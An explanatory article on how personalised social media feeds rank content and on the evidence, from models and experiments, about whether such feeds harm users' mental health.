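# Personalised recommendation, mental health and the case for regulating it like tobacco

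## How personalised feeds work and how harm is measured

Social media and video platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X let people post material and view what others post. Most are free to use, and their owners earn money mainly from advertising. This makes them part of the attention economy, the markets in which free or cheap services make money from their users' time and attention. To hold that attention, all the large platforms rely on recommender systems, software that chooses and orders what each user sees.

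Researchers, parents and lawmakers disagree about whether personalised feeds damage mental health, especially in young people. Some of the suspected harm would be too small to notice over days or weeks but would add up over years. This is one reason campaigners look to tobacco, which also takes years to make people ill, as a model for regulation. Judging the comparison requires knowing what a feed does and what researchers mean when they report that it harms someone.

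### How attention becomes income

Social media companies sell their users' attention, according to a paper by Laura Edelson and colleagues for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University. Advertisers buy it in two main ways. YouTube and TikTok typically charge by the number of people who see an advertisement. Facebook and X more often sell performance advertising, where the advertiser pays when a user clicks a link or buys something.

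When a service charges advertisers by the view, its income from one user is roughly the minutes spent, times the advertisements shown per minute, times the price of each. Advertisers limit the price and users' patience limits the number of advertisements, so the obvious way to raise income is to increase the minutes. A company that charges by the click has more reason to want users to be active, not just present. Edelson and colleagues write that both kinds of company tune their feeds for measures such as session length, engagement and return visits per day, because these represent attention they can sell. Engagement here means any behaviour that a platform can count, such as watching, liking, commenting and coming back.

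Negreiro and Anaç (2026) report in *Addictive design on online platforms*, a note for the European Parliament, that TikTok users spend an average of 137 minutes a day on the app, up from 27 minutes in 2019, and open it about eight times a day.

### From a pool of posts to an ordered feed

A personalised feed is a stream of items that software ranks for one user, using data about that user's behaviour. Each time the user opens the app, the software has a fraction of a second to choose and order a short list from an enormous pool of posts.

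A personalised feed starts with a quick, rough search for candidate posts, because scoring every post for every user would take far too much computing. According to the description X (2026) publishes with its code, its candidates are recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts from everywhere else. To find the second kind, the software turns the user's history and each post into lists of numbers, then picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a close reading of that code, a few thousand posts enter the process, 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the screen.

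Next, a model predicts what this user would do with each candidate. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, reduces the logic to one question: how did similar users respond to similar posts? Past behaviour matters most in answering it. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, with videos averaging 20 seconds and half of them skipped, leaves a record of over half a million responses. X's published list has fifteen predicted actions, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering, blocking the author and reporting the post. LinkedIn's engineers name two main targets in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (2026): a long stay on the post, and a like, comment or share.

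These predictions are less accurate than their reputation suggests. According to Narayanan, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts the feed recommends, and on TikTok with a little over 5%. He argues that the systems are accurate mainly in aggregate, at finding material that many people, or a particular niche, will respond to.

The predictions then have to become a single number. The usual method is a weighted sum: multiply the probability of each action by a weight for that action and add up the results. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Baseline and Incremental*, a paper by engineers at Meta, give this as the basic formula of the Instagram feed, where some of the predictions are amounts, such as seconds of viewing, instead of probabilities. In symbols,

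score = (p₁ × w₁) + (p₂ × w₂) + (p₃ × w₃) + …

where each p is the predicted probability of one action and each w is its weight.

Suppose two videos are candidates for the top place in a user's feed. One shows a friend's first concert, which the user will probably like and might comment on. The other is a compilation of near misses on icy roads, which people rarely like or discuss but tend to keep watching.

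| | Friend's concert | Icy roads |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Probability of a comment | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Probability of watching over a minute | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Score with weights 1, 10 and 1 | 0.20 + 0.50 + 0.30 = **1.00** | 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.70 = **0.85** |
| Score with weights 1, 10 and 2 | 0.20 + 0.50 + 0.60 = **1.30** | 0.05 + 0.10 + 1.40 = **1.55** |

With a weight of 1 on watching, the concert video ranks first. The icy roads video overtakes it once the weight passes 1.375, so it ranks first at a weight of 2. The order changes only because of the company's choice of what to count and how heavily, since the user's tastes, the videos and the predictions stay the same.

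YouTube made such a choice in 2012, when it switched from ranking videos by how likely people were to click on them to ranking them by expected watch time. Narayanan recounts that the old method had filled the site with misleading thumbnails. Outsiders rarely see the weights that a platform gives each signal, but X released its own in August 2026, as Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports. In that code, as JOPR reads it, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, and each second of viewing 0.004, so 125 predicted seconds count as much as a like predicted with certainty. Many early readers of the code thought the weights applied to the likes and replies a post had already collected, but they multiply predictions for one viewer.

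The weights also change over time. Peter Mick tracks each release of X's code in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, and found that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −53.07 in early November and then to −55.72. Chen and colleagues explain that Instagram's engineers edit the scoring formula directly, so they can add or remove a term within hours. Automated live tests on users set the weights according to their effect on the few measures the company cares about most. The engineers report that their latest terms increased the number of sessions and daily active users.

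Their paper also shows that much of a prediction can reflect the user's habits rather than the post. The predicted chance that a user will like a given post has a rank correlation of 0.69 with how often that user has liked posts in the past (0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one). The engineers kept this habitual part in the score and added a second term for how far the prediction for a post exceeds it.

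After scoring posts, platforms re-rank them. Ranking strictly by score would often put many posts from one favourite author in the list, so X keeps an author's first post at full score, cuts the second to 62.5% of its score and the third to 43.75%. It also multiplies the score of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. Platforms add advertisements at this stage, along with material they want seen. Leaked TikTok documents quoted by Edelson and colleagues describe "heating", in which staff push a video until it reaches a target number of views.

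Finally, whatever the user does next becomes training data. LinkedIn updates its model every day. One randomised trial, in which users were assigned to groups by chance so that later differences could be attributed to the intervention, shows how strongly this feedback loop can affect use. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform that wanted to encourage its users to go to bed. Between one and five in the morning, the platform raised the ranking of clips in which celebrities urged viewers to rest. During the campaign week, late-night use in the group that received the boost rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Part of the increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended.

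Luo and colleagues favour the explanation that the recommender had seldom shown these users celebrity clips and so had little evidence that they liked them. The campaign provided that evidence, and later feeds included more celebrity clips. Random assignment makes the rise in use hard to dispute. The explanation is inferred from logs of what the feeds contained and how people responded, but it fits well with the effect lasting after the campaign.

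### The features around the ranking

Ranking determines what comes next, and other parts of the design affect whether the user stays to see it. Infinite scroll loads more posts before the user reaches the bottom, so the page never ends. Autoplay starts the next video without a tap. Push notifications bring people back when the app is closed. Like counts show publicly how many people liked a post, which gives its author a reason to return and check. The European Commission's list of addictive features at TikTok consists of infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendation. "Addictive design" is a legal and political term, not a diagnosis, for features that critics say encourage compulsive use.

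Some of these features also provide data for the ranking. TikTok shows one video at a time until the user swipes, so it records exactly how long they watched each one. In *TikTok's Secret Sauce*, Narayanan argues that TikTok uses a standard algorithm, like its rivals, and owes its success to the design around it.

### Habit, problematic use and addiction

A habit is behaviour that a familiar cue sets off with little thought, such as opening an app in a lift. People can have a strong habit and regret the time it takes, yet stop without much trouble. Addiction is a stronger claim. Scimex's *You're probably less addicted to Instagram than you think* lists the usual signs as difficulty controlling use, cravings, withdrawal symptoms, and carrying on despite harm. A common model in research on social networks has six signs: changes of mood, preoccupation, a need for growing amounts, withdrawal,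 conflict with other people or oneself, and quick relapse. *When time slows down*, an article on addictive use and the sense of time, notes that two people who spend the same time online may differ entirely on these signs, so hours alone do not show whether someone is addicted.

Problematic use lies between the two. It is use marked by loss of control, distress or interference with life, and researchers measure it by questionnaire. Estimates of how common it is vary widely. The Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, which is widely used, has six questions and a total score between 6 and 30. Among 720 students aged 18 to 25 in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, *A cross-sectional study on social media addiction* found 18.3% at or above the cut-off of 24. *The association between fear of missing out and social media addiction* cites an overall rate of about 24% among social media users. In a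 study of 1,204 American adults on Instagram, *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (Anderson and Wood, 2025) found that 18% at least partly agreed that they were addicted and 5% agreed strongly, but only about 2% showed symptoms that suggested possible addiction.

These numbers come from different populations and different tests, so none refutes the others. Anderson and Wood attribute most heavy use to habit, and they think news coverage helps blur the difference between habit and addiction. In three years of American coverage, they counted 4,383 articles with the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 with "social media habit". However, their participants were adults, and most public worry is about adolescents.

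Neither of the main diagnostic manuals lists social media addiction as a disorder. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 lists gaming disorder, defined by impaired control over gaming, growing priority for it over other activities, and continuation despite harm, normally for at least a year. It also has a residual heading for other addictive behaviours. The American Psychiatric Association's DSM recognises gambling disorder and lists internet gaming disorder as a condition that needs more study. Techdirt's *The 'Social Media Addiction' Narrative May Be More Harmful Than Social Media* pointed out that social media addiction is not a recognised clinical addiction as families' lawsuits against Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube went to trial in Los Angeles.

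Measuring addiction does not settle whether a feed harms someone. A teenager who loses an hour of sleep to a feed every night may suffer without meeting any definition of addiction, and a compulsive user may come to little harm. Many studies therefore measure depression, anxiety, sleep or life satisfaction directly.

### How large is an effect?

Those studies use different questionnaires with different ranges, so a two-point change on one scale isn't comparable to a two-point change on another. Researchers therefore divide the change by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's scores vary. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people score within one SD of the average.

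The Indian students had an average score of 19.4 on the Bergen scale, with a standard deviation (SD) of 5.6. If the scores followed a bell curve, about two thirds of the students would score between 13.8 and 25. An effect of 0.1 SD is 0.56 points on a scale that goes up to 30, which no student would notice. But if every score fell by that much, the share above the cut-off would drop from 18.3% to about 16%, which is about 18 fewer students out of 720. The same shift across a country's teenagers would move a great many people below the cut-off.

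An average can also hide who changed. The same 0.1 SD would result if every student improved slightly or if one in ten improved by 5.6 points and the rest not at all, a difference that matters to parents and regulators. A month-long trial also measures only a month's effect, which may understate the harm if it builds up over years or overstate it if people adapt.

### Platform, feature or personalisation

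People who say that social media harms teenagers may mean a whole platform, one of its features, or personalised ranking. Researchers often measure the effects of one of these and draw conclusions about another.

The effect of a platform is the difference between how people fare with it and how they would fare without it. This includes the effects of messages from friends, harassment, news, and the sleep or sport that the app replaced. Researchers can estimate it by asking people to quit, or through a natural experiment, which uses an outside event such as a staggered launch in place of random assignment. The two methods can give different results because a student who quits alone loses touch with friends who are still online, while people in a town the platform has not yet reached have not lost contact in this way.

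To test a single feature such as autoplay, a study should turn it off and keep the account, friends and posts the same. Personalisation is harder to isolate. A clean test would use the same pool of posts and the same screen for two groups and change only the order. One group would get a personalised feed, and the other would get a feed ordered by time or general popularity, with no profile of the user. Real feeds seldom allow this, because switching to time order often also removes posts from accounts the user does not follow. The switch then changes which posts are available to rank as well as how they are ranked. Edelson and colleagues note that many of the safety concerns about feeds are about those posts from strangers. Any benefit from the switch might come from removing them and have little to do with the profile.

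The parts may also work together. If TikTok's swipe supplies the data that make its ranking good, removing either one weakens the other, and their separate effects will not add up to their combined effect. The distinction still matters because each remedy targets a different part. An age limit restricts access to the whole platform, a ban on infinite scroll removes one feature, and a right to a feed without profiling lets users avoid personalisation. A trial in which people felt better after quitting Instagram would support the age limit but would not show that either of the other two remedies works.

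## Why a feed built to hold attention might harm its users

A platform trains its feed on what people choose, so people who use the feed more would seem to be getting more of what they want. This reasoning relies on what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they prefer. Anyone who thinks feeds harm their users has to explain why people keep choosing something that makes them worse off. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, not all of which depend on personalisation.

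### Acting against one's own preferences

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to the host of a party. A guest who empties a bowl of crisps may want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. A host who watches only the bowl can't tell which, and refills it. The platform in their model has no profit motive and wants only to please its users, but it can still make them worse off because it sees what they do and not how they feel about it.

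The model splits each user in two. An impulsive "system 1" reacts to the item on the screen, and a deliberate "system 2" thinks ahead. Kleinberg and colleagues treat system 2's preferences as the user's real ones. If an item appeals to system 1, the user goes straight on to the next item. System 2 gets to decide whether to leave only when an item does not appeal to system 1. Four quantities describe the situation:

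- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 wants to continue.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, which the model's creators call its "moreishness".

At first, system 2 is interested, and the user gains v − W from each item. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. Then system 2 has had enough, but system 1 carries on for another p/(1 − p) items, each of which costs the user W. Therefore

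average session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 does not open the app if the net benefit would be negative. The table shows an invented case in which v is 1.5 and W is 1.

| Feed | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| More lasting interest (q ≈ 0.93, p = 0) | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
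| More moreish (q = 0.9, p = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Still more moreish (q = 0.9, p = 0.9) | 10 | 9 | 0, as the user stays away | 0 (a visit would be worth −4) |

The platform sees sessions grow from 10 items to 14 in both the second and third rows, but the user's benefit rises in one and nearly disappears in the other. If the platform keeps making the feed more moreish, engagement climbs until the user suddenly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why people who announce they are deleting an account are often among the platform's heaviest users.

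Content that is more moreish, meaning harder to stop consuming, can sometimes be better for users. A funny video, for example, can appeal to both a user's impulsive and deliberate systems. When content becomes both more valuable and more moreish, engagement and benefit rise together up to a point, after which benefit falls. The effect of a feature such as autoplay therefore depends on what it plays.

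This model is theoretical and uses no data, so it shows how the harm could arise but not how often it does. In the model, system 2 correctly judges what a visit is worth, so everyone who still uses the app gains something from it, though less than they would from a better feed. For people to be worse off than they would be without the app, they must misjudge what a visit is worth, or something outside the model must keep them there.

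### How today's use raises tomorrow's

Habit is one candidate. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, define addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which using something today increases the desire for it tomorrow, and self-control problems, in which people use more than they would have chosen in advance. They represent habit as a stock that use fills and time drains. In simplified form, with use in minutes a day and periods of three weeks,

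next period's habit = 0.3 × (this period's habit + this period's use)

this period's use = use without habit + 1.15 × this period's habit

The two numbers are estimates from a randomised trial of about 2,000 American adults, covering Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

Suppose an election campaign leads someone to spend an extra hour a day on these apps for three weeks. The extra habit is then 0.3 × 60 = 18, which adds 1.15 × 18, or about 21 minutes a day, in the three weeks after the election. The habit then becomes 0.3 × (18 + 21), or about 12, and adds 13 minutes a day. The effect of a lasting temptation grows instead of fading, because habit adds in every period to the direct effect, which was about 24 minutes a day by the trial's estimate.

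| | Extra use after a one-off hour a day | Extra use from a lasting temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–3 | 60 minutes a day | 24 minutes a day |
| Weeks 4–6 | 21 | 33 |
| Weeks 7–9 | 13 | 38 |
| Weeks 10–12 | 9 | 41 |
| Long run | 0 | 48 |

Habit doubles the effect of temptation. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, or 48 of the participants' average 153 minutes a day.

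Habit alone is not a sign of harm, as they point out, because someone who learns to use an app well or makes friends there will also want to return. Harm requires temptation, and the harm is greater when people fail to allow for that temptation. Participants predicted quite accurately that a cut in use would last, but they behaved as though they had noticed only about a tenth of this effect. They also underestimated their own temptation by about 25%.

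The model has some gaps. It predicts that the effect of setting time limits should grow as the habit fades, but in the trial the effect shrank slightly. It also contains no recommender system, so the temptation could come from ranking, notifications or messages from friends. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) comes closer to the feed itself. In its simulation, runs of similar videos prolonged use and more varied, less popular ones disrupted it, though simulated viewers are weak evidence about real ones.

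The model also gives little information about harm that builds up over years. The extra use levels off within a few months. Allcott and colleagues include a term for the direct effect of accumulated past use on well-being, which would capture such harm, but they could not estimate it from their trial.

### Staying because others stay

People with perfect self-control might still use an app they wish did not exist, if being the only one without it would be worse. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) call this a product market trap in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, and tested for it among American college students in 2023.

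Researchers offered students money to deactivate their account for four weeks. For each of a series of sums, students chose whether to take the money or keep the account, which narrowed the least they would accept to a $20 range. A computer would then draw an offer at random, and a student selected for the study would receive it only if it was above that minimum. Overstating the minimum therefore could not raise the payment, and it risked losing an offer the student would have been happy to accept.

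The students then answered the same question on the understanding that the researchers were also asking all the other participating students at their university to leave. Finally, they chose whether everyone taking part, including themselves, should deactivate, and they could either demand payment for this or give up money to make it happen.

| Average among active users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
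|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted when others are asked to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

About 60% of the 371 TikTok users and 46% of the 235 Instagram users were willing to pay for everyone to leave. The median Instagram user still wanted to be paid $10 for this to happen, so the evidence of a trap is stronger for TikTok. The most common reason people gave for using an app they would rather live without was fear of missing out.

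An alternative explanation is that students dislike technology companies or other people's phone habits. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with navigation apps, and students wanted to be paid to give up the apps even if everyone else gave them up too.

The size of the trap is also uncertain. The researchers told students that a campus-wide deactivation would go ahead if two thirds of the university signed up, which never happened, and Instagram participants put the chance at 45% on average. Only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably value the apps more. In a simpler hypothetical question, 33% of TikTok users preferred a world without TikTok, far fewer than the 60% who would pay for a month without it on campus. In this account, other people's use causes the trap, so a chronological feed could trap people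 just as well.

### Feeds that follow moods and change tastes

Personalisation matters more directly if a feed responds to a user's mood. Kelly and Sharot (2024), in *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*, had 102 people read either two very negative web pages or two neutral ones. The negative pages lowered their readers' mood, and in ten minutes of free browsing afterwards those readers chose pages with more negative text, by about 0.44 standard deviations. Low mood and negative reading therefore reinforced each other, at least for a few minutes.

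Participants browsed the web for themselves, and the analysis covered little social media, so the experiment shows that the loop can exist without a recommender. Kelly and Sharot suggest that recommendation algorithms trained on past behaviour could strengthen it. This is plausible because a person who lingers over sad videos after a bad day leaves the same record as someone who enjoys them, and the next feed contains more of them. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), an audit of TikTok, describes the risk as a system treating passing distress as lasting interest.

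*Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (Milton, Runningen and colleagues, 2026) reports on design workshops with 21 people who had anxiety, depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. Participants said they could not connect what they did on an app with how the feed changed and how they felt afterwards. This is good evidence of frustration, but a study of 21 volunteers cannot show how common the problem is or whether feeds worsen illness.

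A feed might also change what people like. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues argue that software trained to maximise long-term engagement has an incentive to shift users' tastes, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. There may be more material for them, or strong tastes may produce more engagement than mild ones. The researchers simulated users with varied tastes and compared each recommender's effect with how those tastes would drift if users saw random items. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users towards the same taste, and one that considered only the next choice did so to a lesser degree.

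The simulated users followed rules that the researchers had chosen, and Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence occurs in practice. One difficulty in measuring it, according to *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), is telling whether a system has learned about its users, the users have changed, or the system has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective. Real feeds may fall between the two simulated recommenders. Instagram's models, for example, predict immediate reactions, but its engineers set the weights by testing what brings people back.

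### Accounts in which the feed is not to blame

The simplest rival explanation is that personalisation gives people things they like. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), by researchers at Netflix and two universities, estimated from viewing data that switching to popularity rankings would cut engagement by 12%, and switching to an older personalisation method would cut it by 4%. Most of the gain came from matching titles to viewers rather than from simply showing them titles. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), an experiment at Netflix, found that better recommendations raised engagement and moved viewing away from the biggest hits. One possible reason, according to the paper's model, is that a system with little information about a viewer falls back on popular titles.

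Netflix employees worked on the first of these studies, and both measured engagement, which Kleinberg and colleagues argue can rise even as users become worse off. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites evidence on welfare from a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, in which personalised rankings gave consumers substantial though uneven gains over a bestseller list. But researchers usually estimate such gains from people's choices, so anyone who doubts that choices reveal preferences will doubt the gains too. Choosing a film or a product also leaves more time for system 2 than swiping through short videos.

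Unhappiness may also lead to heavy use. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms* uses the term social compensation for the idea that depressed adolescents may turn to social media to escape distress or find company. *Does Social Media Use Increase Depressive Symptoms?* argues for this direction, citing several long-term studies in which frequency of use did not predict later depression. Kelly and Sharot's experiment supports influence in both directions, so gloomy material could be harmful even if unhappy people seek it out.

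According to the displacement account, feeds also crowd out exercise, friends and family, but a feed can replace a worse pastime as easily as a better one. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) contrasts a person who would otherwise spend the evening doomscrolling with a student who is putting off revision for an exam. In the numerical example above, the more moreish feed was worth 1 to someone whose alternative was worth 1. If the alternative is worth only 0.5, the same feed is worth 8. If it is worth 1.1, the user would do better not to open the app.

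### What each account predicts

These accounts can all be true of different people, but they make different predictions about what would happen if platforms or users changed their behaviour. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, stresses the difference between one teenager quitting social media while her friends stay and a whole generation going without it. The predictions below concern well-being unless they mention use, and most are inferences from the theories, not findings.

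| Account | Personalisation switched off | One person quits | Everyone quits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent preferences | Gain if ranking favoured moreish items, loss if it favoured valued ones | Loss for those who judge the app correctly, possible gain for those who do not | As for one person |
| Habit and self-control | If ranking was tempting, use falls at once and keeps falling for months | Desire fades over weeks; the user regains unwanted time but loses wanted time too | Similar, with a larger fall in use if friends had encouraged it |
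| Collective trap | Little change | Loss | Gain |
| Mood feedback | Gain mainly for people in low mood, who may still seek out gloomy material | Gain mainly for people in low mood | As for one person |
| Changed tastes | Feed seems worse at first, then tastes slowly drift | Slow change | Slow change |
| Better matching | Loss | Loss | Loss |
| Unhappiness drives use | No gain, and perhaps a loss of support | No gain, and perhaps a loss of support | No gain, and perhaps a loss of support |
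| Displacement | Depends on what fills any time saved | Depends on what fills the time | Better alternatives if friends are free too |

Most of these accounts, including the one in which personalisation is good for people, predict that they will spend less time on a feed without it. A fall in use therefore cannot show which account is right, and experiments also need to measure how people feel. Felton points out that quitting may not undo the effects of joining, which limits what trials of quitting can show. A girl who has spent two years comparing herself with influencers may go on doing so after she deletes the app.

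## Experiments that change the feed

Many researchers have changed what people see in their feeds, but most were studying politics, and only some measured well-being as well as use.

### Turning personalisation off

In *For you vs. for everyone*, Dekker, Baumgartner and Sumter (2025) asked 88 TikTok users to spend a week with their usual feed and then a week with a less personalised one. Participants answered a daily survey and sent in screenshots of their TikTok use, so the researchers did not have to rely on participants' memory. In the second week, people opened TikTok less often and spent less time on it. They felt more in control of their use but enjoyed it less.

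The study had no separate control group. Everyone had the personalised week first, so anything else that changed between the two weeks would look like an effect of the feed. Exams could have started, or people could have cut down their use because they had to report their habits every day. Starting half the participants on the less personalised week would have removed much of this doubt. The results cover use, self-control and enjoyment, but not mental health.

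A larger trial did have a control group. EU law requires the biggest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. For *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction*, Masciantonio and Gugushvili (2025) had TikTok users in the EU turn personalisation off for two weeks while others carried on as normal. Both groups answered questions about mental health and problematic use before and after, according to *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), a conference talk about the trial. Among the 612 participants, turning personalisation off reduced problematic use but had no measurable effect on mental health.

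Participants knew which feed they had, and those who had just switched off the algorithm may have described their habits more favourably. The trial was also too small to rule out a modest effect on mental health. If its 612 participants were split evenly, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 0.23 SD or more, or perhaps 0.16 SD after adjusting for each person's starting score. Two trials in which people quit Facebook for several weeks found improvements of 0.09 and about 0.06 SD, according to Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*. If turning off personalisation helped TikTok users by a similar amount, this trial would probably have missed it.

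Economists in China have compared the effects of personalisation and the platform more directly on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. In their design, one group uses Douyin as usual, one uses it logged out as a guest, which turns off the personalisation, and one gives it up. Gao (2022), in *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage*, registered a four-week trial with about 75 people in each group. *Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022), the abstract of a talk given later that year, gives the results of a trial with this design. After the four weeks, the group without personalisation used Douyin less than the control group, felt more efficient at work or study, and thought worse of the app. The group that gave up Douyin went back to using it about as much as the control group, and reported lower mental health.

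This result suggests that people who leave the platform lose something that those who lose only the personalised feed keep. The first group probably used Douyin less afterwards because a month of duller videos had weakened the habit. Stale recommendations are a less likely explanation, since the accounts of those who gave up Douyin had been idle for just as long. The evidence is thin, however. With 75 people per group, the study could reliably detect only effects of nearly half a standard deviation or more, and the abstract gives no effect sizes.

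A second Douyin trial, which Gao (2025) registered as *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)*, could answer more questions. It was due to run from 9 December 2024 to 5 January 2025 with 250 people in each group. Gao, Gao and colleagues planned to ask participants every week whether they felt lonely, happy, stressed or anxious, whether they could concentrate and how well they slept. A program would check eight times a day whether people had logged in, and anyone who followed the rules for a week would earn an extra 10 yuan. The registration lists no results. Even this design does not isolate the effect of ranking, because guests also lose the accounts they follow and contact with friends in the app.

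### Putting posts in time order

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run with Meta during the 2020 US election. For three months, consenting Facebook and Instagram users had a feed with the newest posts first. They spent much less time on the platforms and were less active, but their political attitudes and knowledge did not change detectably. The paper does not report on well-being.

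The content these users saw is still relevant to mental health. The chronological feed contained more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, though less uncivil content on Facebook. A chronological feed may therefore be no calmer or more reliable than a personalised one.

In 2023, X let people choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid active American users to use one or the other, chosen at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the trial. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

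| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| People compared | 1,206 | 3,759 |
| Engagement | Up 0.14 SD | Down 0.06 SD, which could be chance |
| Views on policy and current events | 0.12 SD more conservative | No significant change |
| Subjective well-being | No significant change | No significant change |

The engagement estimates have a margin of error of about 0.11 SD for switching on and 0.06 SD for switching off. If the well-being estimates are about as precise, a large effect over seven weeks is unlikely, but the trial could still have missed an effect as large as that of quitting Facebook.

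Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the two columns to the accounts people followed while the algorithm was on. It showed them conservative activists, and some users followed those accounts and kept following them after the algorithm was off. Felton raised the same possibility about quitting. A trial that removes personalisation from experienced users can therefore find no effect even if personalisation changed them when they first encountered it. However, the users who switched the algorithm on had previously chosen the chronological feed, so they may differ from everyone else in other ways.

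### Re-ranking and hiding posts

Researchers can also change a feed without the platform's help. Participants install a browser extension that reorders, removes or adds posts before they appear on the screen. They keep using the same platform and account, but the extension works only on desktop computers, so their phones still show the usual feed.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in people's X feeds. Over ten days, this changed how warmly they felt towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. The result shows that the order of posts can change feelings quickly, at least about politics.

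*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer test with 9,386 American adults, run from September 2024 to February 2025. The researchers assigned people either to the normal ranking on Facebook, Reddit and X or to one of five alternatives, which included moving up posts that showed compassion or curiosity, moving down toxic ones, and adding news from reliable outlets. Compared with the control group, people with the alternative feeds spent 0.37 minutes less a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes less on Reddit, but 0.32 minutes more on X. Hostility between supporters of the two parties fell by about 0.03 standard deviations. The alternative feeds had no effect on well-being, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

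This is the longest of the feed trials, and its null result on well-being counts for more than the others. However, four of the five rankings were meant to reduce political hostility, and none removed personalisation or tried to make the feed easier to leave. Many participants also dropped out. Of 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 qualified for the analysis, and the last survey received 3,739 responses. These losses make the comparison between groups less precise, but the similar dropout rates help protect it from bias.

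Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, some of whom also worked on that trial, found that hiding toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit worsened users' mental health, the opposite of what most people would expect. Their extension used a classifier that estimates what share of human readers would call a post rude or disrespectful, and hid anything above 0.33. The 664 participants had the extension for six weeks and answered standard questionnaires on anxiety and depression.

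Symptoms in the filter group worsened by 0.15 SD relative to the control group, with a margin of error of about 0.1 SD. On the original scales, this was 0.7 points out of 21 for anxiety and 1 point out of 27 for depression. The difference was still there six weeks after the main treatment period. Hiding the same proportion of posts at random had no effect, so the gaps in the feed do not explain the difference.

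The share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either questionnaire also rose by 12 percentage points, more than the average change would suggest. If scores followed a bell curve and everyone's rose by 0.15 SD, at most about 6% of people would cross any one cut-off. Counting people who crossed on either questionnaire raises that figure somewhat, but scores may also have risen mainly among people already close to a cut-off, or chance may have inflated the 12-point rise.

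Loneliness is the most likely reason for the harm. It rose by 0.34 SD, and symptoms worsened most among people whose feeds contained many posts from peers. The effect was 0.17 and 0.21 SD among heavy users of Facebook and X respectively, compared with 0.01 SD among heavy users of Reddit, which is organised around topics instead of friends. Hiding a toxic post from a friend or relative also hides news of that person. The result fits the Douyin trial, in which giving up the app made people feel worse, but one study of 664 desktop users is not enough to establish that hiding toxic posts is harmful. In a much larger study, Stray and colleagues found no harm to well-being from a set of rankings, one of which moved toxic posts down instead of hiding them.

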